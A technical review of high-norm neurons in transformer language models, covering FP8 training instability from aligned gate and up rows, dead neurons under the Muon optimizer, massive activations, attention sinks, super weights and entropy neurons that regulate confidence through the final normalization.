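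Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, found such a neuron while training a model with the Llama-2-7B architecture in FP8, an 8-bit number format with a narrow range. Training diverged after about 200 billion tokens. When they kept the input to the down projection in a more precise format, training no longer diverged, which points to extreme neuron activations as the cause. Earlier FP8 experiments had stopped at about 100 billion tokens, too early for the problem to appear.

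Fishman and colleagues explain the growth with a theorem. It states that a neuron's gate row g and up row u become equal or exactly opposite under three conditions:

- The training loss includes a penalty on the squared length of the weights.
- Training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss plus the penalty is zero.
- The gate is saturated on every example, which means that the sigmoid inside SiLU is almost exactly 0 or 1.

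The argument starts from SiLU(z) = z σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Let xₙ be the neuron's input on example n, δₙ the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's activation on that example, and μ the strength of the penalty. At a stationary point, the pull of the loss on each row balances the pull of the penalty:

μu = −Σ δₙ σ(g·xₙ) (g·xₙ) xₙ

μg = −Σ δₙ [σ(g·xₙ) + (g·xₙ) σ′(g·xₙ)] (u·xₙ) xₙ

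The only difference in form is the extra term with σ′, the slope of the sigmoid. Saturation makes that term vanish. Everything the two equations share can then go into one symmetric matrix:

A = −(1/μ) Σ δₙ σ(g·xₙ) xₙxₙᵀ

The equations become u = Ag and g = Au, so applying A twice returns each row unchanged. Each row must therefore be a combination of directions that A either leaves unchanged (eigenvalue 1) or flips (eigenvalue −1). If A leaves both rows unchanged, then u = g, and if it flips both, then u = −g. Fishman and colleagues conclude that these are the only possible outcomes.

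The last step overlooks rows that combine a direction A leaves unchanged with one it flips. If A leaves the first coordinate unchanged and flips the second, then g = (1, 1) and u = (1, −1) satisfy both equations but are perpendicular. When its gate is open, this neuron computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂², which could be useful. The equations do imply that the two rows have equal length, but the rows are parallel only if they don't mix the two kinds of direction.

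Without weight decay, the left sides of the first two equations would be zero and nothing would tie u to g. If a neuron's only function is to respond strongly to one input direction, decay should bring both of its rows onto the same line, because any part of either row perpendicular to that direction adds to the penalty without helping. A neuron that combines two different conditions can benefit from rows that point in different directions. Fishman and colleagues add that the theorem holds even with a very weak penalty, and that weakening the penalty lets the rows grow longer, which makes the spikes larger.

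The other two conditions hold only approximately in practice. As evidence of saturation, Fishman and colleagues report that the product of the outlier neuron's gate row and the input exceeded 1 in absolute value on about 99% of tokens. But when this product is 1, the term the proof discards is 27% as large as the term it keeps. At 5, it is about 3% as large. AdamW also rescales each weight's gradient separately, which breaks the symmetry used in the proof. The theorem is better understood as a reason to expect alignment in some neurons than as a proof that it must occur.

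The training run gives more direct evidence. Fishman and colleagues followed one neuron that produced outliers, which they chose for its activations rather than its norm. After 8 billion tokens, its gate and up rows were almost uncorrelated. The correlation rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, and both row norms grew over the same period. By 330 billion tokens, the two rows were highly correlated. Other neurons developed strong negative correlations, which the theorem also allows.

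This growth can leave an aligned neuron nearly degenerate in its parameters but with a very strong effect on the model. Once the up row is a multiple of the gate row, it no longer adds a second condition. With 4,096 residual dimensions, the two rows then have only 4,097 adjustable numbers between them instead of 8,192. The neuron also can no longer produce activations of both signs, because SiLU(g·x) and u·x either always agree in sign or always disagree. But its largest activations have grown, and it can change the residual stream more than before.

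Fishman and colleagues' remedy, Smooth-SwiGLU, leaves the aligned neurons in place. It multiplies each neuron's activation by its own scaling factor before rounding to 8 bits, then undoes the scaling, so the layer computes the same function apart from rounding. With Smooth-SwiGLU, 8-bit training remained stable and ran about 34% faster than the 16-bit baseline, compared with 27% when the down projection's input stayed in 16 bits. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 5.55, against 5.59 for the baseline. This shows that the spikes were a problem for the number format, but it doesn't show whether the model needed them.

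Design choices other than SwiGLU may also cause extreme activations. Fishman and colleagues note that their argument also covers other gated layers, and *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that gated layers in general, and normalization placed before each layer, amplify outliers.

### How common is alignment?

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, trained models in a 4-bit format and tracked the absolute cosine between each neuron's gate and up rows, averaged over each layer. They compared Qwen3-1.7B, which uses softmax attention, with GLA-1.3B, which uses gated linear attention and has no softmax. The average rose steadily during training and was higher in Qwen. They suggest that attention in the GLA model passes smaller activations to the feed-forward layers, which leaves less for those layers to amplify.

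A layer's average alignment barely changes when only a few neurons become highly aligned. Each feed-forward layer of Qwen3-1.7B has 6,144 neurons, and if ten of them became perfectly aligned, the average would rise by only about 0.0016. A clear rise therefore means that many neurons have become slightly more aligned or a sizeable group has become much more aligned. The average doesn't show how many neurons have reached the near-perfect alignment in the theorem.

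In finished models, the gate and up rows of most neurons seem to remain only weakly aligned. Shabalin and Piotrowski, whose work covers Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, describe the rows as approximately orthogonal. That is hard to reconcile with Fishman and colleagues' statement that the rows "must converge" with enough training. Weak alignment makes sense if most neurons have unsaturated gates or if their two rows have to detect different things. Strong alignment would then occur only in special cases, which fits with only a handful of neurons producing the most extreme activations.

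Dong and colleagues also measured how heavy-tailed the weights were, using excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution. It rose above 2 and stayed there in Qwen, while in the GLA model it levelled off at about 1.1. A few long rows could produce such values. If eight rows in an otherwise Gaussian matrix of 6,144 rows were five times as long as the rest, the excess kurtosis would be about 2.1. But large entries scattered across many rows could give the same figure, and Qwen's attention matrices had heavier tails than its feed-forward matrices, so kurtosis alone is not enough to determine how many high-norm neurons there are.

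In Dong and colleagues' runs, the largest activations also moved from one position to another early in training, up to about step 5,400 (22 billion tokens). By step 15,000 (60 billion tokens), they had concentrated in a small, stable set of positions. The most extreme values tended to occur in the last four layers. The positions stabilized earlier than the jump in alignment that Fishman and colleagues saw, but the models differ in size, and the stable positions include attention as well as feed-forward outputs.

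An and colleagues trace extreme values to softmax, which forces each token's attention weights to add up to one. When a token has nothing useful to attend to, its attention must still go somewhere, and an extreme signal on one token can help direct it there. On this account, attention creates the need for a very large signal, and an aligned gated neuron is an efficient way to produce it. Dong and colleagues' comparison of the two architectures is consistent with this, though their two models differ in more than the softmax.

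### How the optimizer changes row norms

The optimizer affects how much each neuron's rows change at every step. Muon, which has been used to train the weight matrices of several recent large models, takes a running average of the gradient, M, and decomposes it as M = PΣQᵀ. The matrices P and Q hold perpendicular directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds their strengths. Muon discards the strengths and uses PQᵀ as the update, so every direction has the same strength.

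An update can be equally large in every direction and still have rows of different lengths. Dewulf and colleagues measure this variation with row leverage, which for row i is the squared length of row i of P. For the gate and up projections, which have more rows than columns, this is also the squared length of row i in Muon's update. With m rows and n columns, the leverages add up to n, so their average is n/m.

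For example, a gradient matrix with the rows (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0.01) has perpendicular columns, so Muon only scales each column to length 1. The rows become approximately (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0.01). The first two rows now give updates of about equal size, but the third gives an update 100 times smaller. Its leverage is 0.0001, compared with an average of 2/3. Dewulf and colleagues prove that, in general, a row of length ε has leverage of at most ε²/s², where s is the smallest singular value of M. A neuron with a very small gradient therefore receives a very small update unless s is also tiny.

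Small updates can be self-reinforcing, because a neuron that receives them learns little and contributes little to the output, which keeps its gradient small. In models that Dewulf and colleagues trained with Muon, the leverages split into two groups, one near the average and one near zero. They found the same problem in released models. In Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons met their criteria for being dead, mostly in the first ten layers. In the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the 8,192 neurons were dead by the same criteria. More than 99% of the dead neurons were dead on every dataset tested, so few of them are specialized for a particular kind of text.

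These dead neurons are probably not high-norm neurons. In one of Dewulf and colleagues' training runs, they died early and never recovered, so weight decay should have left them with unusually short rows. Muon also limits how long any row of an update can be, because leverage cannot exceed 1. In a matrix with the shape of Llama-2-7B's gate projection, no row of the update can be more than about 1.6 times as long as it would be if all rows had the same length.

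Dewulf and colleagues propose an optimizer, Aurora, that alternates between equalizing the row lengths of the update and making its directions equally strong again, so that the final update nearly satisfies both requirements. Aurora prevented neuron death in all their experiments. At 1.1 billion parameters, it raised the average benchmark score from 56.0 with Muon to 57.2, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 29.7% to 38.8%. But eliminating dead neurons may not explain the gain, because a simpler variant, U-NorMuon, also eliminated them and averaged only 55.5.

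Aurora equalizes the size of neurons' updates, but a neuron can still develop an extreme weight norm if training consistently pushes it in one direction. Suppose two neurons' weight rows receive updates of the same length r at every step, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1. If one row's updates always point the same way, its norm approaches 10r. If the other row's updates point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and its norm settles near 0.04r. The first row's norm ends up about 250 times as large as the second's.

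## What do high-norm neurons in early layers compute?

Researchers have traced neuron 7890 in the second layer of Llama-2-7B more fully than any other high-norm neuron. It responds strongly to the first token of almost any text and writes a very large value to one dimension of that token's residual stream. From the next layer on, many attention heads attend mostly to that token.

The large value is called a massive activation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a residual-stream value that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Llama-2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. The token that attracts the attention is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also requires a sink to carry little information,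 since a token may receive a lot of attention because it is relevant.

### Why the first token stands out

An attention head gives each token a weighted average of value vectors, which it computes from that token and all earlier ones:

oᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with the weights Aᵢⱼ adding up to 1

The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value vector. Later tokens average several value vectors, which reduces the variance. If the value vectors are independent and have equal variance, the output's variance is the original variance times the sum of the squared attention weights. Equal weights over ten tokens reduce the variance to a tenth of the original, and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 reduce it to 0.54.

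Li and colleagues measured this effect in neuron 7890's own layer. They used sequences of random tokens, because a fixed start-of-text marker would give the first position the same vector every time. Across sequences, the coordinates of the attention output varied much more at the first position than at later ones. The matrix that carries this output into the residual stream preserves the difference and tends to put larger weights on the coordinates where the first token varies most, with a mean rank correlation of 0.32.

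In the feed-forward layer, Li and colleagues picked neuron 7890 because its gate and up rows have large norms, then compared those rows with the normalized input at each position. The first token's input had a high positive cosine with the gate row and a very large product with the up row. Later tokens had a low cosine or a negligible product. Since the neuron's activation multiplies the gate and up responses, it was very large only at the first token.

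Most entries in the neuron's down-projection column are near zero, but a few are very large. One of the large entries writes to residual dimension 2533, so the first token has a massive activation there.

A search that didn't use weight norms also led to a neuron in an early layer. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran one prompt through each model and looked for spikes in the input and output of the down projections. For Llama-2-7B they list a single super weight, entry [2533, 7890] of the second layer's down projection. In PyTorch's layout, this is the weight from neuron 7890 to output dimension 2533.

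### From one large value to an attention sink

The third layer normalizes the stream before computing attention. Suppose one of the 4,096 coordinates has a value λ far larger in magnitude than all the others. The root mean square is then about |λ|/64, and dividing by it sets that coordinate to about 64 or −64, whatever the size of λ. The other coordinates shrink toward zero. The layer then multiplies each coordinate by its learned gain.

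After this step, Li and colleagues measured a magnitude of 1.2568 on dimension 2533, about 263 times the mean of 0.0048 across dimensions. A value so far below 64 implies a learned gain of only a few hundredths on this dimension. The dimension still dominates the first token's vector after this reduction.

An attention head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key. The key is a linear function of the normalized input. When a single coordinate dominates that input, the key is close to a fixed multiple of the weights attached to that coordinate, so it hardly changes from text to text. A head can then learn to produce queries that match this key for almost any current token. Li and colleagues found many such heads in the third layer. In the heads whose main query direction lined up best with the first token's key, nearly every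 token's score with the first token was positive.

### What opens the gate?

To test whether the lack of averaging causes the sink, Li and colleagues stopped the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens, without changing the other tokens' attention. Position 10 became a new sink, so a token doesn't have to be at the start of the text to become one.

Their second intervention left the attention mask alone and pushed the token's attention output away from the average output μ in each layer:

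o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

As λ grew, the token received more attention. Multiplying the whole vector o by λ produced no sink. Li and colleagues also obtained sinks with both interventions in Llama-3-8B, using a factor of 30 for the second.

They conclude that the size of the variance triggers the sink. But a single vector in a single text has no variance, and the second intervention mostly changes the vector's direction. For example, if μ = (10, 0), o = (10, 1) and λ = 30, the intervention gives (10, 30), which points mainly along the second coordinate, while the control gives (300, 30), which points the same way as o. The experiment therefore shows that the attention output has to differ from the average in the right direction to trigger the sink, and that making it larger isn't enough. This makes sense for a neuron that reads a normalized input.

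First tokens consistently match a single gate row, although one might expect less consistency because they differ more from one another than later tokens do. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The first token attends only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed matrix times its own normalized vector. That matrix moves almost every first token toward the same trigger direction.

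In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed at the first position, but they rarely did so at later positions. The other 113 were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely moved from their initial values.

The neuron's response grows quickly once the input lines up with the trigger direction. In Llama-2-7B, the gate and up rows of the neurons responsible are nearly parallel, so once the gate's input is large and positive, the activation grows with the square of the input's component along their shared direction.

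Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to one dimension of the feed-forward layer's normalized input, dimension 310 in Llama-2-7B. Suppose that this coordinate has a large positive value x, and let g₃₁₀ and u₃₁₀ be the entries of a neuron's gate and up rows that read it. If g₃₁₀ is positive, the neuron's contribution approaches

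x² × g₃₁₀ × u₃₁₀ × d

where d is the down column. Mao and colleagues took the three neurons with the largest g₃₁₀ × u₃₁₀ × ‖d‖ and kept those whose down columns had a cosine above 0.9, in absolute value, with the layer's actual output on the first token. Two remained, 10411 and 7890, and their down columns have very similar shapes. This selection uses a single entry of each reading row, so a neuron can rank high without unusually long gate and up rows.

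In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the trigger is dimension 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 on the first token, while no other coordinate exceeded 2. Mao and colleagues fed the layer random numbers and moved the largest one to a chosen dimension. Massive activations appeared when they chose dimension 894, but not when they chose either of two others, so the neuron can evidently be triggered without a real token.

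They then overwrote this coordinate, dimension 894, on the first token of ten ordinary sentences. The first token normally received 89% of the attention in the next layer, on average. That share fell to 46% when the coordinate was set to −7.5 or lower, and the massive activations disappeared. But it stayed near 89% for every value from −2.5 upward, including zero. So a large value on dimension 894 can trigger the neuron, but a sink can form without one. Either other coordinates can also open the gate, or a much weaker response from the neuron is enough to form a sink.

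The remaining 46% may not indicate much of a sink, because early tokens have few others to attend to. Even if every token in a ten-token sentence spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first would receive 29% on average.

### Does the output depend on the text?

Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the two largest massive activations in Llama-2-7B over 100 texts. The activations averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0, each about 5.5% of the average's size. In Llama-2-13B, this figure was only about 1%. A typical activation in Llama-2-7B had a standard deviation of 0.3, larger than its average of 0.2.

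They then set the massive activations either to zero or to their averages over 100 texts, in the layer where these activations first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. Llama-2-7B has at most four of them, on dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the first token and of the first period or line break. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

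| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. These two models need the large values but make no measurable use of their variation, as one would expect from a fixed signal. The test edits the residual stream rather than a neuron, so it covers the combined output of neuron 7890 and any others that write to the same dimensions.

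Later layers use the fixed signal through attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues split each token's attention output into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The part from the massive-activation tokens was nearly the same for every token in a sentence and very similar across sentences, so the head in effect adds a constant vector.

This lets an attention head do very little when no earlier token is relevant. If the head puts 0.95 of its attention weight on the first token, the other tokens share the remaining 0.05, and most of the output is a constant that the rest of the model can learn to accommodate. When a relevant token appears, the head can shift its weight to that token. Su and colleagues describe this as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks.

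Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B cancels its massive activations before it makes its prediction. The feed-forward block in layer 31 writes values of about the same size and opposite sign to the same dimensions. The massive activations therefore mainly affect the layers between the one where they first appear and layer 31.

### Models that can do without the massive activations

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zero-and-average test on many more models. They kept the start-of-text marker that the 2024 test had left out, and used separate averages for first tokens and later ones. Their perplexities on WikiText include:

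| Model | Feed-forward layer | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | gated | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | gated | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Llama-2-7B | gated | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | gated | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | gated | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | gated | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Falcon-7B | ungated | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
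| GPT-2 | ungated | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | ungated | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Using the average is harmless in every row, so none of these models seems to need the variation in these values. Models differ in how much they need the constant itself. Gating doesn't determine this, since Phi-4 has gated layers and barely gets worse without the constant, while Falcon-7B has ungated layers and gets about ten times worse. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would get worse, although the damage tended to be greater where the massive activations appeared and disappeared abruptly.

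The test is also weaker for models without that abrupt pattern, because it edits the stream only where massive activations first appear. In Llama-2-7B, a single layer produces nearly the whole value, so the edit removes most of it. In OPT, the value builds up over many layers, and later layers can keep adding to it after the edit. The unchanged perplexity may therefore mean the test removed only part of the signal.

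Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, compared two places to remove the spike. One was the neuron's activation, before the down projection, and the other was the output of the feed-forward layer. They chose the values to remove by their size, not by the neurons' weight norms. These are their WikiText perplexities:

| Model | Unchanged | Neuron's spike set to zero | Layer-output spike set to zero |
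|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.57 | 6.24 | about 1.1 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.94 | 7.15 | 21,601 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.36 | 4.37 | about 1.3 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.52 | 6.64 | 71,836 |
| GPT-2 | 14.80 | 14.83 | 14.91 |

Raman and colleagues point out that most massive activations are copies that the residual stream carries from layer to layer, and conclude that removing these copies does no measurable harm. That conclusion is too strong for Llama-3.2-3B, whose perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, rose from 10.79 to 14.77. They also report two different baselines for that model on WikiText, 5.57 and 7.83, so the smaller differences deserve some caution.

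They also tried replacing each spike with a mean, and at the layer output this did about as much damage as setting it to zero. This doesn't conflict with the 2024 result, because the two tests used different means. Theirs was the average of all the values in the same tensor, which is tiny compared with the spike, while the 2024 test used the average of the massive activation itself.

Removing the spike at the neuron should also remove it from the layer's output, so it is still surprising that this does so little harm. Raman and colleagues list the largest values for Llama-3.2-3B on one text. Zeroing the neuron's activation of −499 left another activation of −37. The two largest values in the layer's output fell from 328.25 and −303.25 to 24.13 and −22.38. Both became more than 13 times smaller, but the ratio between them hardly changed.

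The next normalization would undo much of that reduction. The two remaining values, which form a smaller copy of the spike, have a combined length of about 33. If the model's other 3,070 dimensions had typical magnitudes of 0.2, their length would be about 11, and the first token's vector would still point mostly in its usual direction. A second neuron with a similar down column could produce the smaller copy, as neuron 10411 writes in nearly the same direction as 7890 in Llama-2-7B. Setting the spike to zero at the layer's output also removes the copy. This would explain the large gap between the two tests, though Raman and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

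Other evidence suggests that the exact size of the spike matters little. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, its largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but perplexity got slightly worse, from 10.1 to 10.4. Models they trained with different normalization formed about equally strong sinks with much smaller spikes. A high-norm neuron is therefore just one way to create a sink.

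The spikes also occur outside standard gated models. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports similar spikes in ungated feed-forward layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes them in models that replace most of their softmax attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. In that paper's example sentence, the spikes again appear on the first token and the first period.

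### Repeated tokens

When asked to repeat one word many times, some chatbots drift into unrelated text that sometimes comes from their training data. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to the same neurons. They ranked the neurons in an early layer by how much each added to the residual stream at the start-of-text marker, then set the top candidates to zero and selected those whose removal sharply reduced the unusually large norms of repeated tokens.

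This search doesn't use weight norms either, but its results overlap heavily with those of other searches. The table compares its results with the most extreme activations from *House of Cards*, the neurons containing the super weights that Yu and colleagues listed, and the neurons that Mao and colleagues identified from the trigger dimension.

| Model | *House of Cards* | Yona and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
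|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 7003 | 7003 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 7890 | 7890, 10411 | 7890 | 10411, 7890 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2427 | 198, 2427 | – | 2427, 198 |
| Mistral-7B | 7310 | 7310, 8572 | 7310 | – |

The last entry for Llama-3-8B comes from a DeepSeek model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Li and colleagues name only neuron 7890, of these neurons, as an outlier by weight norm.

Repetition triggers the neurons because the first attention layer produces nearly the same output for a long run of identical tokens as for a single token. Identical tokens have identical value vectors in that layer, and averaging identical vectors returns the same vector. Different tokens before the run still contribute, but their share shrinks as the run gets longer. If five other tokens precede 1,000 copies of "poem" and a head weights them all equally, the five receive about 0.5% of the weight.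 Yona and colleagues prove that the last copy's representation converges to that of a single token as the number of copies grows. Li and colleagues make the same point in terms of variance, which averaging reduces only when the vectors differ.

A sink appears after about 450 repeats of a token in Llama-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. Some tokens, such as "Another", "bit" and "dust" in Llama-2-7B, never produce a sink when repeated, so the theorem doesn't capture everything that determines whether the neurons respond.

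A token can have an unusually large norm without exactly repeating an earlier token. In Llama-2-7B's first layer, heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, and different heads do this for different groups of tokens. Yona and colleagues found that two tokens from the same group can disrupt the head that handles that group. In the input "Sch Com", the second token had a norm of 16.5 after neuron 7890's layer, close to the first token's 18.4 and far above that of ordinary tokens.

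### What the neuron detects and what it supplies

Neuron 7890 seems to detect a token whose early attention output comes almost entirely from itself or from copies of itself. The first token always meets this condition. The token at position 10 also meets it when researchers block it from attending to earlier tokens, and a token in a long run of one word nearly does. Periods and line breaks often meet it too. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of periods and line breaks line up with the learned gains of the early normalization layers. This gives these tokens unusually large normalized vectors, which cause several heads to attend mostly to the period or line break itself.

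The neuron therefore responds to something about the text but conveys almost nothing about its content. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens that produce massive activations point in various directions before the layer responsible and are almost parallel after it. The layer replaces most of what distinguished these tokens with one shared signal, which later attention heads use as a constant.

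An edit by Yona and colleagues suggests that Llama-2-7B doesn't need neuron 7890's strong responses later in a text. They took the output of the neuron's up row on the second token and reused it for every later token. This prevented repeated words from becoming attention sinks, and the model's scores on five benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point. The edit should also suppress the neuron's large response to the first period or line break, so these benchmarks apparently don't require that response either.

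These neurons may still do something on ordinary tokens. When Yu and colleagues removed Llama-7B's super weight, which belongs to neuron 7003, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Restoring the massive activation raised it only to 50.1%, about 42% of the way back. That estimate may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the original scores to two decimal places. On the other five tests, the recovery was about 31%.

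The super weight multiplies neuron 7003's activation on every token, so some of the remaining damage could come from tokens other than the first. But when Yona and colleagues applied their edit to Llama-7B, no benchmark score changed by more than 1.83 points. The replacement value may explain the difference. Their edit gives later tokens a typical value, much as mean ablation would, while removing the super weight sets the neuron's contribution to that dimension to zero. Both results would make sense if the neuron also adds a small constant on ordinary tokens, but neither experiment tests this directly.

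## What do high-norm neurons in the last layer compute?

Some high-norm neurons in a model's last layer control how confident the model is in its prediction. Each writes a large vector in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. This increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization shrinks all the logits together. The probabilities become more even, but their order stays nearly the same.

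Researchers call these entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Entropy rises as the probabilities become more even. Super neurons work through attention in later layers, but a last-layer neuron has no layers after it, so it can affect only the prediction at its own position.

### From regularizers to entropy neurons

*VISIT*, by Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov, described a similar group of neurons before the name existed. These high-norm neurons were in the last six layers of GPT-2 medium and were active on almost every prompt. When Katz and Belinkov projected the neurons' output vectors onto the vocabulary, the token distributions were unusually close to uniform. They guessed that the neurons act as regularizers, or as a bias that adds a constant to the residual stream, but they did not intervene on the neurons to test this.

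Gurnee and colleagues independently found an entropy neuron, number 945 in the last layer, when they ranked neurons by weight norm. They fixed its activation at a range of values and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Larger values sharply increased the scale that the final normalization divides by and raised entropy, but barely changed the rank of the correct token. Another high-norm neuron, number 2882 in the layer before, writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and had the opposite effect.

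Fixing a neuron's activation shows what the neuron can do, but not what it does on ordinary text. Alessandro Stolfo, Ben Wu and colleagues studied the latter in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, and also explained why such a long output vector has so little direct effect on the logits.

### Directions that the unembedding ignores

Stolfo and colleagues started with the last layer of GPT-2 small and looked for neurons with a high weight norm and a low logit variance. For a neuron with down column d, the logit variance is

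LogitVar(d) = variance over all tokens t of (w_t · d) / (‖w_t‖ ‖d‖)

where w_t is the row of the unembedding matrix that produces token t's logit. Each term is the cosine between the neuron's output and one token's row. The formula uses the variance because softmax ignores any constant added to every logit, so a neuron can change the probabilities directly only by affecting some logits more than others. Dividing by ‖d‖ makes the measure independent of the norm, which is why the search needed both criteria. Six neurons stood out.

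To see where these neurons write, Stolfo and colleagues decomposed the unembedding matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and each singular value in Σ is the length of the logit vector produced by a unit step in that direction. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 such directions, the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755, so the last dozen or so directions contribute almost nothing directly to the logits. The researchers call these directions an effective null space.

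The share of a neuron's output in this space is

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

where V₀ holds the ignored directions. With 12 ignored directions out of 768, a random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768) = 0.125. The six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the ignored space, which would put their ρ close to 1.

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that part of the residual stream goes unused by the unembedding matrix because of dropout, a training technique that randomly sets values to zero and so encourages a model to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout. The unembedding matrix of the version trained with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so. This suggests that dropout contributes to the effect, but doesn't show that entropy neurons need it.

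### How a longer vector flattens the probabilities

Consider a toy model with four residual dimensions and three tokens. The final normalization divides by the root mean square, and the three logits are three times the first three normalized coordinates. Nothing reads the fourth coordinate. Suppose the stream is (5, 3, 1, 1), and a neuron then adds 16 to the fourth coordinate:

| | Before: (5, 3, 1, 1) | After: (5, 3, 1, 17) |
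|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 3 | 9 |
| Logits | 5, 3, 1 | 1.67, 1, 0.33 |
| Probabilities | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 56.3%, 28.9%, 14.8% |
| Entropy | 0.44 | 0.97 |

The neuron triples the divisor, so every logit falls to a third of its value and the order of the logits stays the same. In GPT-2, though, the contribution of LayerNorm's learned shift doesn't shrink, so the order can change slightly.

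The example also shows how a neuron can make the model more confident. If the fourth coordinate is already 17, a neuron that subtracts 16 restores the original probabilities. This is presumably how neuron 2882 lowers entropy. The same mechanism might also explain why Gurnee and colleagues found that raising an entropy neuron's activation sometimes reduced entropy. If the fourth coordinate were −17, adding 16 would shorten the vector.

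Flattening by an entropy neuron lowers the average loss only if the model is overconfident, and otherwise raises it. In this example, flattening raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.57 if the first token is correct, and lowers it from 4.14 to 1.91 if the third token is correct. If the correct token is always one of these two, flattening reduces the average loss only when the third token is correct more than about 16% of the time. The model originally gave that token a probability of 1.6%.

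### The mediation experiment

If this explanation is right, an entropy neuron's effect should mostly disappear when the normalization scale can't change. Stolfo and colleagues tested this on 25,600 tokens of web text. They mean-ablated one neuron at a time and measured the average absolute change in loss in two ways:

- For the total effect, the final normalization recomputed its scale from the altered residual stream.
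- For the direct effect, the scale stayed at its original value.

They measured the total and direct effects of the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and of 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the random neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons they differed greatly, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. In the toy model, the direct effect would be exactly zero.

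The researchers summarize the gap as 1 − direct/total, the fraction of the effect that passes through the normalization scale. They also applied the test to GPT-2 medium, Llama-2-7B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and two Pythia models. In every model, some last-layer neurons wrote mostly into the effective null space and acted partly through normalization. The fraction was around 80% in GPT-2 small, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, but only about 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma. Most of the entropy neurons' effect in the Pythia models and Gemma doesn't depend on the scale, so they are less well described as neurons that only rescale the logits.

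The fraction also compares average absolute changes, so it isn't a true percentage. If a neuron's direct effect raised the loss by 0.3 on every token and the change in scale lowered it by 0.2, the total would be 0.1 and the formula would give −2. An absolute change also doesn't show whether a neuron improves predictions, only that it affects the loss.

Mean ablation tests only the effect of a neuron's variation, so the results also show that entropy neurons do more than add the constant bias that Katz and Belinkov suggested. They might still add a useful constant, which the experiment would not detect.

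### Why a test of direct effects misses them

Direct logit attribution is a common way to measure what a component contributes. It multiplies the component's output by the unembedding matrix while holding the normalization scale at its original value. An entropy neuron changes that scale, so it scores close to zero. A researcher who looked only at direct effects would conclude that the neuron is redundant, despite its long output vector.

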